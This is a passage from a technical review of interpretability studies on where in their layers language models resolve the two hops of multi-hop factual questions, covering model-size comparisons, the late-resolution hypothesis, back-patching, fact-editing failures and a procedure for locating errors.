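| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (0.28) | 13.5 (0.42) | 4.6 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (0.34) | 30.7 (0.38) | 3.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (0.17) | 14.1 (0.44) | 8.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (0.14) | 13.5 (0.38) | 8.5 |

The relative depth at which the model resolves the bridge entity does not change consistently with model size. From the smaller to the larger model, it falls by 0.09 in LLaMA 2 and 0.03 in Pythia, but rises by 0.06 in LLaMA 3. The three models with about 7 billion parameters differ by up to 0.11, more than any of these changes.

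In each family, the final attribute appears earlier relative to model depth in the larger model, by 0.04 to 0.08. This is at most weak evidence that size matters, because if size made no difference, all three pairs would shift in the same direction one time in four.

Model family matters more clearly at the stage where the model prepares its output. An MLP update first promotes the answer at an average relative depth of 0.79–0.87 in the four LLaMA models and 0.62–0.64 in the two Pythia models. Within each family, the average differs by 0.04 or less between model sizes. These averages cover only the queries in which some MLP update ranked the answer first. The share of such queries ranges from 18% in LLaMA 3 8B to 69% in LLaMA 2 13B.

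### The small gap in LLaMA 3 70B

In LLaMA 3 70B, the two hops are only 3.6 layers apart on average, or 4.5% of the model's depth. In the other five models, the gap is 14–27%. Biran and colleagues' three methods first detect a transfer between the two tokens at layer 29.1 on average. The averages for all three stages of the standard account fall between layers 27 and 31. Biran and colleagues block attention over a seven-layer window, which is almost twice the gap between the hops, so it could not separate the stages.

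A gap this small is possible, since attention can move a bridge entity in the layer after it forms. But the two averages again cover different queries. Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the end of the description in 63% of the 70B model's correct queries and the final attribute at the answer position in 86%, so as few as 49% may have had both. If shortcuts produced early answers in some of the other queries, the gap could look narrower than it is.

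In LLaMA 3 70B, the copy of the bridge entity at the answer position first becomes readable at layer 35.2 on average, 4.5 layers after the answer does, which adds to the doubt about three separate stages. Of the six models, this one's averages are the hardest to fit to those stages. It is also by far the largest, but with only one model of that size, we can't tell whether size is the reason.

### How much weight the averages can bear

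Each family has only two sizes. The LLaMA 3 models cover a wide range, but in the other two families the larger model has less than twice as many parameters as the smaller one.

The questions also differ between models because Biran and colleagues selected them separately for each model, based on what it answered correctly. This left 172 questions for Pythia 12B and 656 for LLaMA 3 70B. A larger model is likely to answer more obscure questions correctly, and it may recall obscure facts in later layers. The 70B model could therefore resolve the bridge entity late because its questions are harder. Averaging only over questions that both LLaMA 3 models answered correctly would remove this problem.

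Patchscopes results also depend on model depth. The method tries every layer of the second run, so a state gets about 96 chances to succeed in a 32-layer model and about 240 in an 80-layer model. With more chances, the first success should come earlier in the deeper model. This can't explain why the bridge entity appears relatively later in LLaMA 3 70B, but it might contribute to the final attribute appearing earlier.

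In LLaMA 3 8B, the measured locations depend strongly on the questions. Using Patchscopes on two-hop questions from MQuAKE, Liu and colleagues found the bridge entity at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, while Biran and colleagues got 8.9 and 13.5. These differences, 0.13 and 0.11 in relative depth, are larger than any in the table between two sizes of the same model family. Liu and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test a 70B model, and they don't claim that their findings hold at every scale.

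### Do deeper models stretch the same computation?

Relative depth (layer number divided by total layers) is the right scale for comparing models only if deeper models spread the same computation over more layers. If the first hop took about nine layers in any model, raw layer numbers would be the better comparison.

In LLaMA 3, relative depth predicts where the 70B model resolves each hop better than layer number does. If the 70B model resolved each hop at the same layer number as the 8B model, the averages would be 8.9 and 13.5. At the same relative depth, they would be 22.3 and 33.8. The observed averages, 27.1 and 30.7, are much closer to the second pair. In LLaMA 2 and Pythia, however, all four averages for the larger models are closer to the smaller models' layer numbers. This is weak evidence because the two predictions for these models differ by only 0.7 to 4 layers, but it means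 the support for relative depth comes from a single large model.

More direct support comes from Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They took Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and trained a linear map from every layer $l$ of the smaller one to every layer $m$ of the larger one. They then measured the relative error of each map $f_{lm}$:

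$$\frac{\left\lVert h_m^{\text{14B}} - f_{lm}\left(h_l^{\text{1.5B}}\right)\right\rVert}{\left\lVert h_m^{\text{14B}}\right\rVert}$$

Layers at the same relative depth in the smaller and larger models matched best. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model mostly takes smaller steps through the same computation. However, the error used to compare layers covers the whole state, and a bridge entity makes up only a small part of it, so the first hop could happen at a different relative depth in the two models without much effect on the overall match.

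*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* offers a more controlled comparison, because looped transformers reuse the same layers and can be made deeper without adding parameters. The study trained small models on invented biographies of up to 100,000 people, running an 11-layer block either four or eight times. It then measured how many loops a model needed before single facts, such as a person's employer, reached 95% of their final readability. The eight-loop models needed 1.78–1.94 times as many loops as the four-loop models, so recall took nearly twice as many layers when the depth doubled.

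The models didn't need those extra layers. When the researchers trained every loop to produce the answer, with a separate readout for each, the facts were almost fully readable after the first loop. The stretching therefore depends on how the models are trained. Ordinary language models also learn from the output of their last layer alone, so their training doesn't directly reward finishing a hop early. That could be why the hops are spread across more layers in the Qwen models, although the study didn't test pretrained models.

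Recall also came later in models that stored more facts. In the eight-loop models, it was nearly complete 48% of the way through with 20,000 people and 84% of the way through with 100,000. A model with more parameters has more capacity for the same facts, so by this reasoning LLaMA 3 70B should recall them at a smaller fraction of its depth than LLaMA 3 8B. It does so for the final attribute but not for the bridge entity.

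### Gemma, Qwen and Claude

Zahedi and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B-it, which is smaller than all six of Biran and colleagues' models. In the U.S. questions, the capital became readable at the last token at a relative depth of 0.79, far later than the 0.38–0.51 in the table. But Zahedi and colleagues used the Jacobian lens instead of Patchscopes, so the gap doesn't show that Gemma resolves the second hop later.

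Models of similar size can differ even when tested with the same method. In the attention-cutting experiment in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, the relative depth at which later tokens stopped depending on the bridge entity ranged from 0.56 to 0.86 across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The main source for Claude is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which numbers layers from 0 to 100 to show their relative depth. It samples 25 evenly spaced layers, about 4 points apart.

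Gurnee and colleagues wrote 50 two-hop prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". They swapped the Jacobian lens direction of the bridge entity with that of a random alternative from the same category. Swapping spider for ant, for example, changed the answer from 8 to 6. The new entity's answer became the top prediction in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

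The difference between 54% and 70% is eight prompts, and the 95% intervals overlap (about 40–67% and 56–81%). These percentages measure how often the swap works. Because the researchers made the swap at every token at once, the result can't show whether Claude uses the bridge entity at the end of the description or at the answer position.

An experiment on Sonnet 4.5 timed the two hops by swapping either the bridge entity or the answer in different ranges of layers. The bridge swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than the answer swap. If that means 17 points on the experiment's depth scale, the gap is within the range found in the six open models. The gap is also evidence against the idea that the direction for a bridge entity such as "spider" simply contains some of the direction for its answer, "8", because both swaps should then have taken effect at the same depth.

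Another test addresses the same worry. For each bridge entity, the researchers averaged states over prompts that hinted at it with different clues and asked different questions about it, so the average shouldn't favour any one answer. They split this average into a part that 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part made up only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% when they swapped the remainder.

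These results don't identify a layer for the first hop in Claude. The lens becomes informative at about layer 38 of 100, and all six averages for the bridge entity in the table are below that. If Sonnet 4.5 resolved its first hop at the same relative depth as LLaMA 3 70B, the lens would probably not show the beginning of that step.

An experiment that doesn't depend on the lens suggests that Sonnet resolves the entity at around that depth. Gurnee and colleagues fed it sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a blend of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the state at that token reflected the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it was close to one country or the other. Resolving a blended name differs from resolving a description, but both require the model to arrive at one entity. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the representations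 they found with the lens change with model size.

For still larger models, the available results cover accuracy but not layers. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested whether 15 models with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters could combine facts without writing out their reasoning. When three of them, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, had to recall both facts of a two-hop question from memory, they answered 37–64% correctly, although they knew every fact. A study of layers that keeps only correct answers would therefore discard many questions even in the largest models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which also did not measure layers, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on as many as a trillion tokens. None reliably beat guessing on a simple two-hop question about birth years, even with the facts in the prompt.

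### Do more hops use more layers?

If a model resolves one hop after another, it should need more of its depth for a longer chain. Csordás and colleagues tested this by skipping one layer at a time for the tokens up to a certain point. They recorded how much each skip changed the updates that later layers made at later tokens. If $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$, the depth score is

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

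A higher score means later layers matter more. With 20 MQuAKE questions for each number of hops, the score did not rise for longer chains. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that extra hops don't move the answer to later layers of Llama 3 8B.

However, the depth score is poorly suited to detecting a second hop at the answer position. Csordás and colleagues choose a dividing point within the answer and count only effects on the tokens after it. By then, the model has already produced the start of the answer, which requires it to have resolved both hops. They also average the score over all the answer's tokens, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out. That paper describes a 2025 follow-up that found no systematic difference in relative depth use between model sizes or levels of difficulty. The follow-up also averaged over answer tokens, and it tested commonsense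 text and mathematics but not two-hop factual questions.

For one two-hop question in Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues replaced each token's state with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to test how late in the model that token still mattered. Replacements in the second half of the model had very little effect. That halfway point is close to the relative depth of 0.56 at which Llama-3-8B stops reading the bridge entity, but Gemma's handoff comes at 0.74, so not every model stops using the description by the middle.

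In arithmetic, the results from Llama and Claude seem to conflict. Csordás and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B needed all the numbers in a calculation until about the middle of its layers, and didn't need the numbers for later steps in any deeper layers than the others. They took this as a sign that the model doesn't use the result of one step to compute the next. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and applied the lens at the last token. 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking at about layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 in the final layers. Editing each value at the matching depth changed the answer.

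The two experiments differ in both the models and the tokens they examine. A model could gather all the numbers at the last token by the middle layers and then work through the steps there. Replacing the states of the earlier tokens would show when the model had gathered the numbers, but not the order of the steps. Similarly, a model could use more layers at "is" to answer a two-hop question without "Imagine" mattering in later layers.

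In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) studied tasks that need no stored facts. One of their prompts lists a colour (indigo) and an animal (camel), and asks for the first letter of whichever entry the instruction selects. They patched the states of the selecting word in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and looked for the layer after which the patch stopped changing the answer. This boundary was at about the same layer for two-step tasks as for one-step tasks. They warn that questions requiring recall may shift the boundary. The three-layer delay in Gemma's handoff on the Dallas question is only weak evidence that they do.

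Looped transformers use more depth for longer chains. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, one model with a four-layer block, trained with six loops, reached 80% accuracy on 6-hop chains after four loops (16 layers) and on 12-hop chains after six (24 layers). Another model with a four-layer block, trained on longer chains and with a varying number of loops, needed two loops (8 layers) for 6 hops and five (20 layers) for 12. Both models used at most about 2.7 layers per hop, so a gap of 3.6 layers in LLaMA 3 70B is long enough for a hop in principle, although these small models were trained specifically on such chains.

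The researchers also checked that the models use the intermediate entities they find. On 10-hop chains, they replaced only the part of one token's state that identified the current entity. The next entities in the chain changed within one more loop, and so did the final answer. When the replacement came from a chain that had reached the same entity through a different relation and had the same relations left to follow, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases.

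Reusing layers gives these models an advantage over ordinary transformers, because a fact they can recall in one loop is available in every later loop. But ordinary transformers can also learn to use deeper layers for later steps. Csordás and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer and a layer-sharing one from scratch on mathematics problems, and both learned to do this, the layer-sharing model more so. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on such problems mostly failed to produce the same pattern.

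## Using location to diagnose wrong answers

A model can recall both facts needed for a two-hop question and still answer the question wrong. Liu and colleagues found 1,029 two-hop MQuAKE questions for which Llama 3 8B gave both facts correctly when asked for each separately. It failed 420 of these questions (41%), and GPT-J failed 298 of 531 (56%). Researchers who know where in the model each hop normally happens can try to find out which one went wrong.

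### The late-resolution hypothesis

Biran and colleagues proposed that models sometimes find the bridge entity too late to use it. Suppose John Lennon is ready at the description end after layer $b$ of a model with $L$ layers. That leaves the second hop only the layers from $b+1$ up. Suppose also that the model can recall Lennon's marriage only in a certain set of layers $S$. The chain can then succeed only if at least one of those layers is still to come:

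$$S \cap \{b+1, \dots, L\} \neq \varnothing$$

For example, if a model can recall Lennon's spouse only in layers 5 to 20 and has identified Lennon by the end of layer 8, it has twelve layers left in which to recall her. If it identifies him only after layer 22, it has none. The same model would still complete "The spouse of John Lennon is" correctly, because his name is in the prompt and recall can start in the lowest layers.

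The argument depends on facts being easier to recall in some layers than in others, which fact-editing experiments support. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) used a method that writes a new fact into the MLP of a single layer. Editing early layers worked best when the fact was the first hop of a question, and editing late layers worked best when it was the second. Writing the same fact into several layers nearly doubled multi-hop accuracy, raising it by 15.5 percentage points.

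*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* reports a similar asymmetry for AlphaEdit, a method that writes into early MLP layers. Three models answered 30–58% of questions correctly when AlphaEdit had changed only the first fact, but 6–12% when it had changed only the second. The hypothesis predicts this, but the asymmetry could also arise because AlphaEdit ties its change to the name of the fact's subject, and a two-hop question never names the subject of its second fact.

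Both experiments concern facts that researchers placed in particular layers. Facts from ordinary training may be available in more layers. Yu and colleagues object to the hypothesis for this reason, citing earlier studies in which the higher attention and MLP layers also store knowledge.

### Is the bridge entity late in wrong answers?

If the hypothesis is right, the bridge entity should appear in higher layers when a model answers wrongly. Biran and colleagues compared questions that each model answered correctly with questions it failed despite knowing both facts. The table gives the average layer where Patchscopes first recovered the bridge entity at the end of the description, and the average layer where any of their three methods first detected a transfer to the answer position.

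| Model | Bridge entity, right answers | Bridge entity, wrong answers | Transfer, right answers | Transfer, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 8.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 17.0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 11.2 | 9.3 |

The bridge entity appears later in wrong answers than in correct ones in four of the six models, and slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. By chance alone, at least four of six models would show a delay about a third of the time. The largest delay is three layers, in LLaMA 3 8B, where the bridge entity is still readable with 20 layers left on average. These averages could mask a few very late cases, but the typical wrong answer doesn't seem to occur because the model ran out of layers.

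These averages also leave out every question in which Patchscopes never found the bridge entity. In LLaMA 2 7B, it found the entity in 56% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones. In Pythia 12B, the rates were 73% and 61%. For those two models, failing to resolve the bridge entity at all may be a bigger problem than resolving it late. The delay might also accompany wrong answers without causing them, if models are slower to recognise obscure entities and also recall other facts about them less reliably.

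In five of the six models, the transfer starts earlier in wrong answers, which Biran and colleagues interpret as information leaving the end of the description before it is ready. But their attention knockout experiment counted a block on right answers only if it made the answer wrong, while on wrong answers it counted any change in the generated text. The second test is easier to meet, so it would tend to find an earlier layer even if the transfer happened at the same layer in both groups.

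### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues' main test of the hypothesis gives the model more layers. They run a prompt the model gets wrong and save the state of one token after a source layer $\ell_s$. They then run the same prompt again and use the saved state to overwrite that token's state after a lower target layer $\ell_t$:

$$h_i^{(\ell_t)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell_s)}, \qquad \ell_t < \ell_s$$

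The second run continues from there and generates an answer. This is called back-patching. In the example above, copying the state at "Imagine" from layer 22 to layer 8 would make the representation of Lennon available before most of the layers that can retrieve the fact about his marriage. The method can be used without knowing which entities are involved, because the copied state comes from the same question.

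Copying between some pair of layers at the end of the description corrected 32–66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. Doing the same at the answer position corrected 36–62%. In LLaMA 2 13B, copying worked best from low layers at the end of the description, and from high layers into low layers at the answer position.

Results were better at the answer position in all four LLaMA models. Biran and colleagues suggest that the steps at that token may fail more often, but the gap is sizeable only in LLaMA 3 8B (47% against 39%).

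### The best pair for each question

In these success rates, a question counts as corrected if any pair of layers gives the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs with the target below the source, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. Someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which pair to trust. Biran and colleagues acknowledge this and present back-patching as a method of analysis, not a practical way to answer questions.

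With so many attempts, an accidental success becomes more likely. If each of 496 pairs had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer at random, independently of the others, at least one would succeed for 39% of questions. Real pairs aren't independent, since neighbouring layers hold similar states, so this is only an illustration. Patchscopes can already recover the right answer from the answer position in 33–65% of wrong answers, so a copied state might make the model more likely to give that answer without supplying anything the second hop lacked.

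Fixing one pair of layers in advance avoids having to select the best pair for each question. Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Patching*, copied states from layer 15 to layer 8 of LLaMA 2 7B and trained a classifier to decide which tokens to patch. On 1,024 questions from MuSiQue, a multi-hop benchmark, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 23.6%. Asking the model to write out its reasoning gave 27.4%. The gain from patching corresponds to about 6% of the questions the model had got wrong. Biran and colleagues could correct 41–42% in the same model, but they chose the best pair of layers each time.

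The comparison is rough. Jan and colleagues didn't limit their questions to those where the model knew both facts, and extra depth can't supply a missing fact. Their classifier also selected nearly every token, so in practice they moved almost the whole prompt back by seven layers.

Another check is to insert a state that can't help. Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, repeated back-patching at the last token of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, and compared it with inserting a state from another prompt with a different answer. The questions involved adding days to a weekday, and the model got 96% right with one addition and 36% with two. Serval tried 78 pairs of layers on 210 questions and tested the two best pairs again.

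With the best pair, accuracy was 36.7% using the question's own state and 29.0% using the unrelated state. Most of the patched accuracy therefore didn't depend on returning the right information to a lower layer. The table shows how many percentage points higher accuracy was with the question's own state than with the unrelated one in each run.

| Run | Layer 16 to 13 | Layer 19 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
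| First run, 210 questions | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| Second run, 420 questions | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| Third run, the original 210 questions | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| Third run, 420 new questions | 8.6 | −1.0 |

One pair does better in the first and third runs, and the other does better in the second. Serval concludes that back-patching effects of this size are not a reliable sign of where a model computes the second hop. But the copy from layer 16 to 13 beats its control in every run, so extra depth may help a little. Weekday arithmetic also differs from recalling facts, and we can't tell from the experiment how many of Biran and colleagues' corrections would remain under the same control.

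*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) applies such a control to written questions in the looped Ouro models. The study selected questions that a model got wrong after one loop and right after three. It then replaced the first loop's attention queries, the vectors that determine which tokens a head attends to, with those from the third loop. In the 2.6-billion-parameter model, replacing queries in the last quarter of the layers corrected the answers to 63.6% of 110 questions. Inserting queries from a different question instead corrected 38.2%.

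That leaves a gap of 25.5 points (95% interval 16.4–35.5), which is much better evidence that something specific to the question was missing in the first loop. The high rate for the wrong queries is partly expected, because the model chose among four answers and choosing again at random would correct about a third of its errors. The prompts also contained passages stating both facts, so the model failed to find information in the text rather than to recall it from memory.

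### Knowing a fact in the wrong layers

Better support for the idea behind the hypothesis comes from a model whose training was completely controlled. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, an 8-layer model learned 40,000 invented facts, each on its own. It also trained on 273,600 two-hop questions that used only 95% of those facts, so the other 5% never appeared as part of a chain.

The researchers tested new two-hop questions in four groups, based on which of the two facts had appeared in chains during training. They also trained a looped version of the model, whose top four layers share parameters with the bottom four.

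| First fact practised in chains | Second fact practised in chains | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model can use a fact that appeared in training only on its own as the first hop of a two-hop question, but not as the second. Suppose Lennon's marriage were such a fact. When the model learns it, the lower layers find Yoko Ono and the upper layers only turn her representation into an output. When the marriage is the second hop, the lower layers find Lennon and the upper layers must apply "spouse" to him, which they never had to do with this fact in training.

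The model therefore stores the fact, but not in the layers where answering a two-hop question requires it. To test this, the researchers trained only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, feeding those layers the internal states for an entity and a relation instead of the words. This training included no two-hop questions, yet accuracy on the two failing groups rose substantially.

The looped model solves the problem by sending the states from the first pass through the same layers again. This works only if the inferred bridge entity's state is similar enough to that of an entity named in the prompt for the lower layers to process it. The cosine similarity between the bridge entity's state at layer 5 and the named entity's state at layer 1 was −0.003 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped model.

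Looped models also did well on natural-language questions from Wikidata, answering 74–79% correctly when only the second fact had not been practised in chains, and 62–66% when neither fact had been.

These failures support the premise that a fact's layer matters, but they don't involve a late first hop. The standard model forms the correct bridge entity by layer 5 in questions it then answers incorrectly, so measuring when that entity appears wouldn't reveal the error.

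Pretrained models also don't show the small model's near-total failure. Llama 3 8B answered 59% of the two-hop questions for which it could recall both facts. The same fact appears in many contexts during pretraining, which probably gives the upper layers some of the training that the small model lacked.

### When the bridge entity wins

A model can also reach the bridge entity and give it as the answer. Yu and colleagues tested LLaMA 2 7B on 568 chains of three people, using possessive prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". Out of three names, the model ranked the right answer (Leopold) highest in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity (Maria, Mozart's mother) in 42.4%, and the source entity's own spouse (Constanze) in 5.3%.

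They traced the difference with logit flow. When the model wrongly chose the bridge entity, the last token drew more heavily on the upper layers of the first relation, "mother". The states there can already produce "Maria", as they do in "Mozart's mother is". The last token picks up this information at about layer 28, close to the top of the model. The remaining layers promote both names, but Maria more than Leopold.

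Yu and colleagues say this partly agrees with the late-resolution hypothesis. The second hop starts late, but the upper layers do hold some of the knowledge it needs. The right answer forms, but the bridge entity outcompetes it.

Their remedy, back attention, lets a lower layer attend to the higher-layer states of other tokens. For example, a lower layer at "spouse" or "is" could use Maria's representation from an upper layer at "mother", and the layers above it could then recall facts about her. The model can finish every layer for "mother" before it starts on the next token, so it doesn't need to look ahead in the prompt.

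On arithmetic tasks, a one-layer transformer trained with back attention was as accurate as an ordinary two-layer one. When Yu and colleagues added back attention to four pretrained models, accuracy also improved on five reasoning datasets. Back attention learns what to retrieve during training, so unlike back-patching, it doesn't require anyone to choose layers for each question using the known answer.

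The improvements are encouraging in practice, but they are weaker evidence about why the original models failed, because new parameters and further training can raise accuracy even if depth was never the problem. Comparing back attention with an ordinary attention layer of the same size, trained on the same data, would separate the effect of its design from the effect of the added parameters and training.

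### Newly learned facts that don't compose

Fine-tuning produces a similar failure, and the location of the fault is clearer. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* changed facts in three models, for example by making someone a citizen of a different country. The edited models stated the new fact 97–100% of the time, and they already knew 86–91% of the second facts. But they correctly answered only 30% of 213 two-hop questions in which the changed fact came first. Before the edits, the models correctly answered 51–54% of the same questions using the original facts.

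To see what the second hop had to work with, the study compared the state at the description end with the unedited model's state for the new entity in a neutral sentence. If $h$ is the first state and $e$ the second, the measure is

$$D = \frac{\lVert h - e\rVert^2}{\lVert e\rVert^2}$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, the median of $D$ at layer 24, where later tokens finish reading the bridge entity, rose from 0.70 before fine-tuning to 0.79 after, which means the state moved slightly away from the new entity. The share of questions in which the state was closer to the new entity than to the old one increased from 23% to only 38%. So although the model could state the new fact, its state at the point where the second hop reads the bridge entity was still closer to the old entity in most questions.

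The wrong answers are consistent with this. After learning that gelato comes from Portugal, Qwen2.5-7B still named Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated. In other cases it gave the new bridge entity as its answer. Asked for the official language of the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship, it answered "Latvia", her new country. Errors of this second kind made up 25–56% of the total, both after ordinary fine-tuning and after CaKE, which adds practice questions written by another language model. CaKE scored no better on these questions overall, at 27–34%.

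Inserting the right entity's state at the end of the description raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%, regardless of the method used to train in the new facts. The correction was chosen by a rule, and only the right entity worked, so this is much stronger evidence than back-patching. Adding $D$ to the training objective gave 62–71% accuracy across the three models.

Facts that a model already knows can have the same problem. On questions such as where the author of a given work died, inserting the author's state at layer 8 raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 27% to 39%. In another test, retraining the model on first facts it already knew, with $D$ in the objective, raised accuracy on new two-hop questions from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. The retraining added no information, so at least some of the original errors came from how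 the model represented the bridge entity.

The study calls the second hop intact, which is fair if it means that fine-tuning didn't damage it. But the second hop wasn't fully reliable to begin with. Even with the right entity's state in place, the unedited models answered only 57–68% of the questions correctly, although they could recall 86–91% of the second facts. Perhaps 20 to 30 percentage points of error therefore come from the transfer, the second hop and imperfections in the replacement.

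### Assigning an error to a step

The following procedure starts with the simplest checks. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is".

1. Ask for each fact separately, in several wordings. If the model doesn't know who performed "Imagine", the first hop fails for lack of knowledge, and if it doesn't know Lennon's spouse, the second does. This is the most reliable sign, and it can account for most errors. In Shalev Merin's questions about capitals, Qwen2.5-7B was right 98% of the time overall and 99.5% of the time when it could name the city's country.

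2. Look at the wrong answer. The spouse of a different singer suggests a wrong bridge entity. "John Lennon" suggests that the model got as far as the bridge entity and stopped. This is only a hint about where to look. The first kind of answer can also come from a shortcut. The second doesn't clear the first hop, because fine-tuned models often name the new bridge entity while the description end still resembles the old one.

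3. Replace the state at "Imagine" with the model's state for "John Lennon" in a neutral sentence, at a few layers early in the reading window. Then do the same with another musician. If only Lennon's state produces "Yoko Ono", the fault lies in the first hop. This is the best sign from inside the model, and it is more trustworthy over a set of similar questions than for a single one. It doesn't distinguish a missing bridge entity from a late one or one in an unusable form. A decoder can suggest which it is, but Patchscopes misses the bridge entity in about half of LLaMA 2 13B's right answers too. If the replacement fails, that doesn't clear the first hop either, since the inserted state may lack something the later layers need.

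4. If Lennon's state doesn't help, stop all later tokens from attending to "Imagine" in every layer. If the wrong answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't using the description, which points to the transfer. If the answer changes, something did get across, and the second hop becomes the likelier suspect. This is the least certain assignment. Blocking attention can change an answer for unrelated reasons, and if attention extracts the final attribute while it moves information, the transfer and the second hop are a single step.

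5. Use back-patching only on a set of questions, with a pair of layers chosen on other questions and with states from unrelated prompts as a control. An improvement over the control shows that extra layers help. It doesn't show which hop needed them, because a state copied to a lower layer gives both hops another chance.
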